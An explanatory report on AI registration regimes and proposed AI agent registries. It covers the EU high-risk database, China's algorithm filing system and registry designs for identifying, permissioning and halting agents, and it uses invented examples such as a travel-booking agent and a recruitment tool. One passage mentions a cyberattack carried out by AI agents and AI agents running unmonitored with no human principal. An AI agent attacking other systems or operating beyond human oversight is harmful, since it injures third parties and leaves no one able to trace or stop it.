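# AI registration databases as templates for agent registries

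## What AI registration is and what an agent registry would do

AI registration means entering information about an artificial intelligence product, or the company behind it, in an official list called a register or registry. Each entry covers one product or company and typically has fields for a name, a contact, a description and a purpose. China already requires companies to register certain algorithms and AI services. The European Union has written a similar duty into law for AI systems in sensitive uses such as schooling and policing. In 2026, officials in China and Singapore and a member of the US Senate put forward plans to extend registration to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by using tools and acting on other systems.

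Governments have long kept registers of things that can do harm. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which proposes national registers of advanced AI models, reviews the precedents. The US Food and Drug Administration lists drug manufacturers with the products they make, and it records medical devices by identifier, model and version so that officials can follow a device through its life. In the EU, anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data. Aviation has registers too. A company that registers must name someone to accept the legal papers that begin a lawsuit. Regulators can use the register to see whom to contact, whom to inspect and which products a new rule would affect.

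### Notification, registration, review and licensing

People use "registration" loosely for at least four legal tools, which give a regulator very different powers. One of these, notification, only requires someone to tell the regulator what they intend to do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers this enough for an analytical laboratory with low-activity radiation sources. The nearest example in AI was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to tell the US government about any model trained with more than 10^26 floating point operations, the basic calculations used to measure training compute.

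Registration, in the plain sense, means putting something on a list. In the European Commission's text of the EU's AI Act, *Article 49* requires a provider (whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) to register itself and its high-risk system before the system goes on the market. The provider enters the data, and the Act's safety requirements are in other articles.

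China's July 2023 rules for generative AI are an example of filing with review, in which officials check a system before listing it. Public chatbots and their underlying models must pass this check, and MERICS, in its *Artificial Intelligence* timeline, calls the result "a de-facto licensing regime". The Cyberspace Administration of China approved the first eleven models in August 2023. Licensing proper forbids an activity until an authority approves it. The OECD describes it as a "go or don't go" process, and its examples include driving a car and launching a new medicine. The OECD advises restraint because a licence can keep out newcomers as well as dangers.

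A regime called "registration" can in fact be a form of permission. Under the IAEA's guidance, a dentist with an X-ray machine can submit a safety assessment and receive an "authorization by registration", while a radiotherapy clinic needs a licence. The guidance reserves this lighter form for activities with simple procedures, safety built into the equipment and operations that vary little, and few AI agents would meet those criteria.

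Proposals for AI can blur the line between registration and licensing. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, presented registration as a modest first step, with licensing as a possible later one. Yet they also wanted to outlaw the use of unregistered models above a size threshold and to strike off models whose developers made deceptive disclosures. Together, these powers would let an authority take a model off the market. The scheme stops short of licensing only because developers could register and proceed without waiting for approval. McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, argued for keeping registration and licensing separate because safety evaluations and standards were still too immature for a regulator to enforce with confidence.

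### What an entry can describe

Suppose Marta asks a travel app to book a weekend in Lisbon for no more than €600, and a small hotel there receives her booking followed by four duplicates. A developer trained the AI model, which is the network itself before anyone builds it into a product. A travel company built the app, which is an AI system, on that model. The app contains an agent, which consists of the model, its instructions, a hotel search, access to calendars and a means of payment. The bookings came from an agent instance, one running copy of that agent, which had Marta's card, her spending limit and a task that would end by the evening.

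A register could hold entries about any of these, and each would give the hotel's owner different information. An entry for the developer would give the address of a company that may not know the travel app exists. An entry for the model might give its size, training compute and test results, which matter to a government that tracks what AI can do but hardly matter to a hotel. An entry for the system would identify the travel company, so the owner would know where to complain, and would give the app's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider declares for it. An entry for the agent could add that it can make payments.

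Only an entry for the instance would show whether anybody had authorised five bookings. Instance entries are also by far the hardest to keep, because a popular app could start millions of instances in a day, while there may be only a few dozen developers worth listing. In an article on infrastructure for agents, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) want identifiers that work whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and that keep track when someone copies an agent, splits it into versions or merges it with another.

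Existing regimes have settled on different units, and different events set off the duty:

| Regime | Unit registered | Trigger | Authority | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk systems | Provider and AI system; for public bodies, also their use of it | Intended purpose in a listed high-risk area | European Commission | Unclear: August 2026 or December 2027 | European Commission |
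| China's algorithm filing | Algorithm and its provider | Algorithm generates content or can sway public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules December 2021, portal August 2022 | MERICS; McKernon and colleagues |
| China's generative AI filing | Public chatbot and its underlying model | Release to the public | Cyberspace Administration of China | Final rules July 2023 | MERICS |
| US executive order on AI | Model, reported by its developer | Training compute above 10^26 operations | US federal government | 2023, since revoked | McKernon and colleagues |

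The European date is uncertain because an amendment of July 2026 moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Pinsent Masons, *Law delaying EU’s ‘high-risk’ AI rules finalised*) but did not postpone the separate article on registration. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, points out that companies may therefore have had to register by August 2026 in a database that the Commission will not open until the second half of 2027. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. The requirements in newer laws on frontier models, the general-purpose models near the limit of current capability, depend partly on the size of the company.

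### What an agent registry is for

None of these regimes used the agent as the unit of registration. An agent registry would hold entries about agents, their providers or their running instances. Its sponsors want it to show who is responsible for an agent, what the agent is allowed to do, and how someone can reach or stop it.

Proposals for agent registries most often aim to establish who is responsible for an agent. Hadfield and colleagues start from a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators traced the agents to OpenAI, but they might not be able to trace an operator who hides its involvement, or an AI that runs on poorly monitored computers with no human behind it. Hadfield and colleagues describe a third-party registry that ties each agent to a principal, the person or company it acts for. The registry issues an identifier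 that, like a number plate, means little on its own but that others can trace through the registry. Singapore's plan is closer to an employer's inventory. The government's technology agency wants to track the owners and activities of the agents that its officials use, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026).

Number plates work partly because police stop cars without them. Hadfield and colleagues' design makes checking optional, so a criminal could leave an agent unregistered and lose access only to the banks, shops and hotels that require an identifier.

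The plans differ on whether they cover what an agent is able to do or what it is permitted to do. The two can differ widely. Marta's agent, for example, is able to pay any price, but she allowed it €600. In its May 2026 policy paper, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, China asks officials to "explore" registration platforms with digital identities, a search function and declarations of capability. Gizmodo reports that Estonia plans an identification code for each agent. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, wants people to be able to set permissions, such as allowing an agent only to view data or to spend up to a fixed sum. Estonia has not announced a starting date or a means of enforcement.

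The third question, how to reach or stop an agent, has received the least attention. The *AI AGENT Act* summary from Senator Warner's office (2026) proposes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, keep a registry of trusted agents and be able to "quickly curtail products that violate consumers' trust". Removing an agent from the registry has an effect only if websites check the registry before letting agents in, which the draft bill partly provides for. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the US standards institute NIST would have to find or develop open protocols for verifying an agent's identity and registration status, and for withdrawing a user's consent.

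People disagree about whether a government should run any of this. Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, expects private companies to build most of it, because there is money in giving users agents they can control and in helping websites tell honest agents from malicious ones. In Chan's view, governments mainly need to let others verify official IDs. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, also hopes to avoid a mandate, through three tiers of registration: a bare identifier, a fuller registration that brings legal protections, and one that requires a surety bond, which is money pledged in advance against harm. Hadfield has moved in the same direction, from proposing a compulsory government register for large models in 2023 to proposing a third-party registry for agents that needs no new law.

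Chan's argument is weakest on the third question, as Chan largely concedes. Customers rarely choose a product because it makes the whole system more stable, so companies have less reason to build ways to halt many agents at once in an emergency. After the crash of 1987, a regulator gave stock exchanges standard rules for halting trading.

### Four tests for a register

Four tests catch most of the ordinary ways registers fail. One is coverage, the share of things that belong on a register that are on it. Hadfield and colleagues conceded in 2023 that most people who comply would mean no harm, but argued that a register still helps because the authorities can look harder at whoever stayed off it. That argument holds only if coverage is high enough for an absence to stand out. A register can also include too much, so McKernon and colleagues set a threshold to keep out thousands of low-risk models.

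A registry is accurate if its entries are true. Developers may avoid reporting for several reasons, including the time it takes and the prospect of further regulation, so McKernon and colleagues propose fining them a percentage of turnover and requiring business customers to check that a model is registered. Neither measure verifies what developers report. The American register of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens goes further, with inspections and background checks on key staff.

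An entry can also be accurate when filed and wrong a month later, so whether entries stay up to date is a separate test. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. That may be often enough for a trained model, but the travel company could give its agent a new payment tool at any time, and the agent's entry could then be wrong until the next update.

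The last test is whether a registry helps someone who meets an unknown agent, such as the hotel owner in Lisbon with five bookings on the screen. Under Hadfield and colleagues' 2023 proposal, developers would disclose details only to governments, and the owner could learn little more than that a model was registered. The EU database will be more open because *Article 71* in the European Commission's text makes most of it public and machine-readable. But a travel app is not a high-risk system and would have no entry, and even for a system that has one, the owner would first need to know which system had made the booking. The owner could find this out if the agent carried an identifier. In the 2026 design, a counterparty can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists or ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile. A hotel might only want confirmation, while a bank facing a large transfer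 would want the principal's name and proof of authority.

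## Registration by declared purpose: the EU database of high-risk systems

The European Union uses an AI system's intended purpose to decide whether it belongs in the database of high-risk systems. If two companies built products on the same AI model, one for scheduling staff holidays and one for choosing whom to hire, only the company with the hiring product would have to register.

An invented example can show how the parts of the law fit together. A software company in Gdańsk sells Shortlist, a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Its customers include a town council and a supermarket chain.

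### How a purpose makes a system high-risk

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two routes to high-risk status. The first is for AI used as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, and the database does not cover it. Shortlist falls under the second, Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, policing, border control and employment. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) mentions analysing CVs as a high-risk use, along with evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications.

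In *High-risk AI systems*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, calls the intended purpose "a decisive factor" in classification. The Act's definition of that purpose, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. A provider therefore cannot declare one purpose in one place and contradict it in another. The company could not call Shortlist a filing aid in its manual while promising employers their five best candidates on its website.

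A system's purpose can also change after the sale. Suppose the supermarket chain drops Shortlist and sets up a general-purpose chatbot to screen applicants. The chatbot's provider never declared a recruitment purpose, so the database would have no entry for this use. Because the chain gave the system its high-risk purpose, Article 25 of the Act can make the chain the provider, and the chain must then register the system. The chain may struggle to describe the operating logic of a product it did not build. Under the July 2026 amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the chatbot's original provider need not hand over documentation if it clearly specified that customers should not turn the product into a high-risk system. A regulator would also have to discover the chain's use of the chatbot without help from the register.

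### Registering the tool and its public users

Before the first sale, the company carries out a conformity assessment, checking Shortlist against the Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, human oversight and so on. For a recruitment tool the company does this itself and then signs an EU declaration of conformity. Some biometric systems need a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out assessments.

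Registration comes next. The European Commission has put a prototype of the database online, and the site's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the procedure. The company first registers as a provider and proves its identity, with documents that vary by member state. It then fills in an online form for each high-risk system it sells and supplies the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Article 49 has no approval step, so the company can start selling once it has submitted the form.

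The town council has a separate duty because it is a public authority and a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Before it starts using the tool, Article 49(3) requires it to register itself, select Shortlist in the database and register its use. EU institutions have the same duty. They will probably appear in the database more often as users than as developers, since a survey by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) found more users than developers among them of systems that might fall under Annex III.

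The supermarket chain has no such duty, although a recital to the Act allows private deployers to register voluntarily. A candidate whom the council rejects could look up its use of Shortlist, while one whom the supermarket rejects could find the tool in the database but probably no sign that the supermarket uses it. Since most jobs are in the private sector, the database will miss most of the hiring that such tools affect.

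Under Article 26(8) of the Act, a public deployer such as the council may not use Shortlist if it finds that the tool has no entry, and it must inform the provider or the distributor. The rule gives companies that want public contracts a commercial reason to register, and it works without an inspector. McKernon and colleagues wanted all business customers to check a register of models in this way, but the AI Act limits the check to public bodies. The supermarket could therefore buy an unregistered tool without breaking the rule. The check also depends on the council recognising that the tool is high-risk, and a small council with no AI specialist may believe a salesperson who says it isn't.

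AI for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply, goes into national registers instead of the EU database. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section of the EU database.

### What the form contains

The company has thirteen fields to complete for Shortlist, one of them optional, and the council has five. A provider that considers its system exempt from high-risk status has seven to complete. The table follows the European Commission's *Annex VIII* as it stands after the July 2026 amendment.

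| Field | Section A: provider of a high-risk system | Section B: provider claiming an exemption | Section C: public deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person submitting on its behalf | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative | If there is one | If there is one | No |
| Identity of the system | Trade name and a traceable reference | Trade name and a traceable reference | Link to the provider's entry |
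| Intended purpose | Yes, with the components and functions the system supports | Yes | No |
| Information the system uses and its operating logic | "Basic and concise" description | No | No |
| Condition for the exemption | No | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the exemption | No | Deleted in 2026 | No |
| Status, such as on the market or recalled | Yes | Yes | No |
| Certificate from a notified body | Details and a scan, if there is one | No | No |
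| Member states where the system is available | Yes | Deleted in 2026 | No |
| EU declaration of conformity | Copy | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes, except for biometrics, policing and migration | No | No |
| Web address for more information | Optional | No | No |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | No | No | Summary of findings |
| Data protection impact assessment | No | No | Summary, if the law requires one |

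Officials can check some of these answers against outside evidence. The provider has to prove its identity, and a notified body could confirm a certificate number, though Shortlist will not have a certificate. The answers that matter most to a job applicant are harder to verify. The company describes the tool's purpose, the data it uses and how it works in its own words, and the council writes its own summaries of the two impact assessments. Neither Article 49 nor Article 71, which governs the database, requires anyone to read this text before it is published.

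The European Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page on the prototype site lists 23 systems, which look like test data. One entry, apparently for a recruitment tool, describes the information used as "data of candidates". The same field reads "ABC" in another entry and "Test" in a third. A medical diagnosis system is listed under employment, and a power-grid management system under essential services, although energy systems belong in national registers. The prototype accepted all of these entries, but the Commission could still add checks before the database opens. Testers often enter nonsense, so the entries don't predict what real companies will write.

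An honest entry could be almost as uninformative. "Shortlist analyses the content of applications to assess suitability for a role" would arguably meet the requirement for a basic and concise description, but an applicant could not learn from it why the tool ranks one CV above another. No field covers error rates, the number of people a tool has assessed or the AI model it uses. The instructions for use will probably be the most useful part of the entry, because Article 13 requires them to cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the means of human oversight.

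The council's part of the form may also become less informative. A fundamental rights impact assessment examines whom a system could harm and how the deployer will supervise it, while a data protection impact assessment covers the handling of personal data. The July 2026 amendment lets a deployer reuse parts of the data protection assessment in the fundamental rights one. It also requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a template questionnaire. These changes save the council some duplicated work, but they could make the two summaries in the database very similar.

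### Systems that providers consider exempt

Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Meeting any one of four conditions can be enough: the system performs a narrow procedural task; it improves the result of work a person has already finished; it looks for patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review; or it does preparatory work for an assessment.

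Shortlist would not qualify because it ranks candidates, which is a clear case of profiling. EU law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance at work, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. If the company also sold Tidy, a tool that only puts CVs into a standard layout, Tidy would have a good claim to be performing a narrow procedural task. The profiling rule may leave the exemption open to many other systems, since the EDPS found that EU institutions reported little profiling by their potential Annex III systems, though it relied on the institutions' own accounts.

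The company decides for itself whether Tidy is exempt. It must document its assessment before the sale and show it to a national authority on request. Article 49(2) also requires the company to register Tidy in the EU database, using the shorter form in Section B. The exemption therefore removes the safety requirements for high-risk systems but not the duty to register.

Companies must register even products they consider exempt, because they make that assessment themselves and have a great deal to gain from an exemption. If the company added a "suitability score" to Tidy and kept calling it a formatting tool, it would avoid the conformity assessment, risk management and human oversight that Shortlist needs. With the entry, regulators can at least see that the company has claimed an exemption and know whose assessment to ask for.

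This works only if providers accept that their product falls under Annex III. A company could instead argue that Tidy is ordinary office software and not a recruitment system under the Act. It would then have no exemption to claim and nothing to register. A dishonest or careless provider would find this easier than filing a doubtful claim in a public database.

Providers have had to make these judgements without final guidance. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for classification guidelines, according to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It later published a draft with practical examples, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and held a consultation on it until 23 July 2026. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those that had lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules, largely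 because guidance and technical standards were missing.

### The dispute over registering exempt systems

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register exempt systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. A Commission FAQ described the change more mildly, as "reducing the registration burden" for systems that perform low-risk tasks in high-risk areas.

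There was a reasonable case for not requiring exempt systems to register. Under the Act's own test, they pose no significant risk, and the provider has already documented its reasoning, which an authority can ask to see. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act also says that, when the original law was being prepared, an estimated 85% of AI systems would have faced no requirements. A supplier of formatting software could reasonably object to having to register when most of the industry did not.

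The European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, objected to the deletion in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026. Sixty signatories of a joint statement also objected. The problem with the Commission's plan is that an authority can ask for a provider's assessment only if it knows the provider has made one. Without a database entry, a wrongly exempted ranking tool would look from outside like the many software products that the Act does not regulate.

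The European Parliament and the Council rejected the deletion. Pinsent Masons reported that their deal on the package kept the duty, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the result as a simplified registration procedure. In the final text, dated 8 July 2026, Parliament and the Council call registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They also deleted two of the nine fields in Section B to make the duty more proportionate.

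Point 7 had required a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system exempt. A reader of Tidy's entry will now learn that the company relies on the condition about narrow procedural tasks, but not why the company thinks it applies. The reader could still compare that claim with the declared purpose or the company's advertising, and complain to a regulator if they did not match. The change seems to spare the company little work, since it has to write the full assessment anyway and could have summarised it in a few sentences.

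Point 9 had required a list of the member states where the system was available. National authorities do much of the supervision under the Act, and this list would have let the Portuguese authority, for example, find the exempt systems sold in Portugal. It will now see the provider's address in Gdańsk, which reveals little about where the customers are. The field remains for high-risk systems such as Shortlist, so the authority loses the list only for exempt systems, whose classification nobody but the provider has examined.

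### When the duty to register begins

The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's general starting date. Henning reported that the database would not open until the second half of 2027, so a company could not register Shortlist there in August 2026.

The European Commission has only the prototype online, although some websites state that a registration portal opened in February 2026. The confusion is understandable, because the front page of the Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* describes the site as the official database. The same page also carries the label "POC", short for proof of concept. In August 2026 the site's entries still looked like test data. The Commission's *Providers* page listed a company called "High Risk Test CY" and another whose web address led to Google. On the Commission's *Deployments* page, a "Stockholm Border Control Agency"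 used an agricultural monitoring system, and eleven of the fifteen entries shown had the same date, 18 June 2026. The registration instructions in the Commission's *Documentation* consisted of the word "text" under each heading.

It is harder to say whether the legal duty to register began without a database. Article 113 of the Act sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026, with exceptions. The July amendment postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the safety requirements and the main duties of providers and deployers. For Annex III systems, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Section 5, which contains the registration duty in Article 49.

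On a literal reading, the duty to register has applied since August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, does not discuss Article 49 but warns companies against assuming a blanket postponement, because the amendment delays only particular obligations. The *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) alert also gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for obligations the amendment had not postponed. Lawmakers might have had a reason to let registration start first. They justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and a company needs neither to submit its name and a description of its product. They were also considering registration at the time, since they edited the form in the same amendment.

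Article 49 arguably does not apply until December 2027. It covers high-risk systems and systems that a provider considers exempt under Article 6(3), but Article 6, which determines whether a system belongs to either group, does not apply until then. The form also requires a declaration that the system meets safety requirements that are not yet in force. One argument for the August date is that Article 49 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the amendment did not postpone, but this does not resolve the problem with the declaration.

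The transitional rule in Article 111(2) makes the August date even harder to defend. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III", unless their design changes significantly afterwards. SRD takes that date to be December 2027 for Annex III systems. If so, a version of Shortlist that went on sale in October 2026 would be exempt, and the company would not have to register it. Tidy is not a high-risk system, so the exemption would not cover it. Read literally, the law could require the company to register its harmless formatting tool from August 2026 but not its ranking tool, which lawmakers are unlikely to have intended.

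An oversight is a more likely explanation. Article 49(4) in the European Commission's current text still refers to point 9 of Section B, the list of member states that the same amendment deleted. This suggests that nobody checked Article 49 closely when the package was put together. A court might still apply the text as passed.

Lawyers and officials have mostly written as though registration was delayed along with the other high-risk rules. Pinsent Masons lists it among the high-risk duties that the amendment delays. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as limited to Chapter III, without separating the chapter's sections. The Commission's FAQ on the Act, in a version from August 2026, says the obligations for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027 and mentions registration among their providers' duties, but gives no separate date for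 Article 49. The FAQ is weak evidence on this detail of timing because it still uses August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, which the amendment had replaced.

The December date is the better reading for Shortlist, and the company risks little by relying on it. The Act's main fine for breaches of this kind, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, applies to providers who breach Article 16 and deployers who breach Article 26. Both articles are in Section 3 and start to apply in December 2027, as does the rule that forbids the council to use an unregistered tool. Member states can set penalties for other infringements, but an authority would find it awkward to punish a company for not registering in a database that had not opened.

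Even after December 2027, the database could fill slowly. The transitional rule covers a type of system once the provider has lawfully sold one unit, and the provider can then keep selling units of the same design. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could sell it to supermarkets for years without registering it. For tools intended for public authorities, such as the council's copy of Shortlist, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030.

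## Filing by algorithm type: China's public algorithm register

The older of China's two AI filing systems sorts software by technique. Its first public list, from August 2022, includes the recruitment apps Zhaopin and Liepin. Liepin's algorithm suggests candidates to employers, much as Shortlist does, and EU law would therefore classify it as an employment system. The Chinese list puts it in the same category as the video site Youku because both use data about people to choose what to show them.

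### Which services must file

Four Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued rules on "algorithmic recommendation" on 31 December 2021. The term covers software that selects, ranks or generates what people see online. The rules took effect on 1 March 2022, and the online filing system opened the same day, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). The CAC published its first thirty entries in August 2022, which some timelines give instead as the opening date.

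Article 24 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (DigiChina translation, 2022) requires providers to file if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Such services can shape what people think or get them to act together. Providers must file within ten working days after launch, whereas EU providers must register before the first sale.

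The rules define neither phrase. After consulting officials, 卢, 李 and colleagues (2023) report in *探析生成式 AI 系列（一）*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, that the main yardstick is a 2018 regulation. The regulation lists forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), plus anything else that lets the public voice opinions or can mobilise them, so most internet services could fall under it. Companies generally decide for themselves whether it covers them, and foreign companies with users in mainland China must do the same.

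Some companies have read the test very broadly. Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, filed an algorithm that predicts when a parcel will arrive. Such an algorithm seems unlikely to sway public opinion, so Cainiao may have filed it to be safe. A tool sold only to employers, like Shortlist, might not need to be filed, since the public can't use it to express opinions.

On 10 January 2023, a second set of rules extended the register to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Article 19 of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (AGORA, 2022) requires filings from service providers and from "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes both sets of rules as current law. It interprets the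 rules as requiring technical supporters to file only if they too have public opinion or mobilisation capabilities, although Article 19 states that condition only for providers.

A company that buys its technology from a supplier must make its own filing as a provider, whether or not the supplier has filed, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's guide to the procedure, *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*. A company that is both a provider and a supplier files twice. Baidu has two entries for its ERNIE model, one for the consumer app and website and another for products it sells to businesses.

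### Five types of algorithm

The 2022 rules name five types. The table's definitions and percentages follow 卢 and colleagues, who broke down the 223 entries on the register in January 2023. Its examples come from the CAC's first list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022).

| Type | What the algorithm does | Example, August 2022 | Share of entries, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Chooses content using data about the user | Taobao's shopping suggestions | 52.5% |
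| Search and filtering | Finds content that matches a query, or picks out content that meets set conditions | 360's web search | 32.7% |
| Ranking and selection | Puts content in order | Weibo's list of hot searches | 8.5% |
| Generation and synthesis | Creates or edits text, images, sound or video | DingTalk's conversion of voice messages into text | 4.5% |
| Dispatch and decision-making | Matches supply with demand or plans routes | Meituan's assignment of orders to couriers | 1.8% |

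These categories are loose. DingTalk's dictation feature is in the same category as Kuaishou's tool for restyling people's photos and videos, which could deceive someone far more easily. Baidu filed its algorithm for finding and handling illegal posts under search and filtering, along with its ordinary web search. Readers can therefore learn little from an algorithm's type about how much harm it could do.

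Lawyers initially wondered whether deep synthesis differed from the existing category of generation and synthesis. The CAC resolved the question by listing the two as a single option on its filing form (Han Kun, 2023). Its first separate list of deep synthesis algorithms, reported in June 2023, had 41 entries (Yicai Global, *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms*). The seventh batch, in August 2024, added 487 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*).

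### From the form to the filing number

A company first files information about itself, which CAC staff check by hand before the company can continue. The company then describes the algorithm. Finally, a service provider names the products that use the algorithm, while a technical supporter explains how it supplies the technology to others.

The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents to prepare: a signed undertaking, a statement of how the company handles responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the text that the company proposes to make public. Companies enter the rest of the information in an online form. Pekingnology's newsletter article *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* describes the form using the CAC's user manual of February 2022. The table combines that description, the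 public fields that 卢 and colleagues describe, and the columns of the first list.

| Part of the filing | What the company submits | What the register publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name, registration number, address, licence, monthly active users, statement on safety responsibility | Name |
| Algorithm: basic information | Name, type, launch date, version number, field of application, self-assessment report, proposed public text | Name, type, main use and public text |
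| Algorithm: detailed information | Kinds of input data, any biometric or identity data, training datasets, intervention strategies, risks and safeguards | Nothing |
| Product | Name, service offered, means of access, functions, any real-name requirement, any earlier government approval | Name and form, such as app or website |

The most substantial item is the self-assessment report, which the company writes itself. According to Zhong Lun, it covers the algorithm's workflow, data and model, how staff can intervene in its results, its use in the service, the risks, the measures against them and a conclusion on safety. Providers of deep synthesis must also explain how they moderate content, label what the software generates, correct rumours and protect users' rights.

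Readers of the manual disagree about whether companies must list their training datasets. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, treat the list as a requirement, while Pekingnology describes that part of the form as optional. If it is optional, the CAC may know much less about how companies train their algorithms than the form suggests.

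Article 25 gives officials 30 working days to process a filing once the company has submitted everything. If the materials are complete, officials must grant the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. Otherwise, they must refuse and explain why. On this wording, a complete but unconvincing self-assessment would pass. Zhong Lun reports that the process can take more than two months in practice because officials may send filings back for revision.

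That could mean officials look at the substance too. But the lawyers interviewed for Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* between April and June 2024 mostly regarded algorithm filing as easy and largely a formality, at least compared with the newer filing for generative AI services, in which officials test the model. Filing could involve two months of corrections and still be a formality if the corrections concern paperwork.

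The company must then display its number prominently in its app or on its website, with a link to the public information. App stores must check the filings of deep synthesis apps, and Zhong Lun reports that the major stores began checking before an app launches. A developer of a face-swapping app may therefore need a number before release, even though Article 24 appears to allow filing up to ten working days afterwards.

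### One entry, field by field

Youku's recommendation algorithm has been on the register since the first list. The company reproduces the public fields on its own site, in *优酷算法推荐服务公示*.

The first two fields give the name, "Youku personalised recommendation algorithm", and the type, personalised recommendation. The third is the filing number, 110108381509702220011, which a reader can partly decode by comparing it with others. The first six digits are the government's code for Haidian, a district of Beijing. The next eight are the same in all of Youku's numbers and seem to identify the company. The remaining digits appear to be the type (2), the year (22) and a serial number (0011). The number doesn't indicate a version, and its type digit isn't wholly reliable. Youku's algorithm for catching illegal content has a 5, which elsewhere marks dispatch and decision-making, but Youku's page lists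 the algorithm under search and filtering.

The most informative field in the entry is "basic principles", where Youku explains that it collects the gender, age and region that users supply, along with their viewing and search records. A model predicts the preferences of groups of people, and Youku uses the predictions to show them videos and "commercial information", both on Youku and in other companies' apps.

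Under "Operating mechanism", Youku adds that the system adjusts to what people browse and mixes in other kinds of video so that they don't see too much of the same thing. Youku also tells users where to manage recommendations in the settings. It doesn't disclose how much weight the model gives age relative to viewing history, or whether the model is designed to keep people watching longer.

The last two fields are the application scenario and the purpose. Youku lists parts of its own site as the scenario, such as the videos around the player, and gives the purpose only as showing users audiovisual content. Neither field mentions advertising or other companies' apps, and neither does the one-line description in the August 2022 list. A reader would learn about them only from the basic principles. Someone skimming the register for ad-targeting algorithms would probably miss this one.

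Other entries on the same page are more useful. Youku's chart of popular searches counts the previous day's searches and displays the top thirty terms, a rule that an outsider with the search data could check. Youku also explains that its algorithm for detecting illegal content handles clear cases automatically and sends uncertain ones to a person. A user whose video was removed could learn from this that the decision may have been made without human review.

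### What researchers have learned from the register

When the first list came out, the BBC reported that Chinese internet giants had handed "algorithm data" to the government, and Bloomberg raised the possibility that regulators had seen the underlying software. Sheehan and Du compared the public entries with screenshots in the user manual to find out what the CAC was collecting. They found no sign that companies had to hand over code, but the screenshots showed requests for datasets and a safety self-assessment, neither of which appears in the public entries.

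Sheehan and Du found the early public entries almost empty of meaningful detail. Weibo's entry for hot searches, for example, describes a score that adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". They remark that someone who had never seen the algorithm could more or less have guessed this. Their judgement is fair for Weibo but a little harsh on the better entries from Youku.

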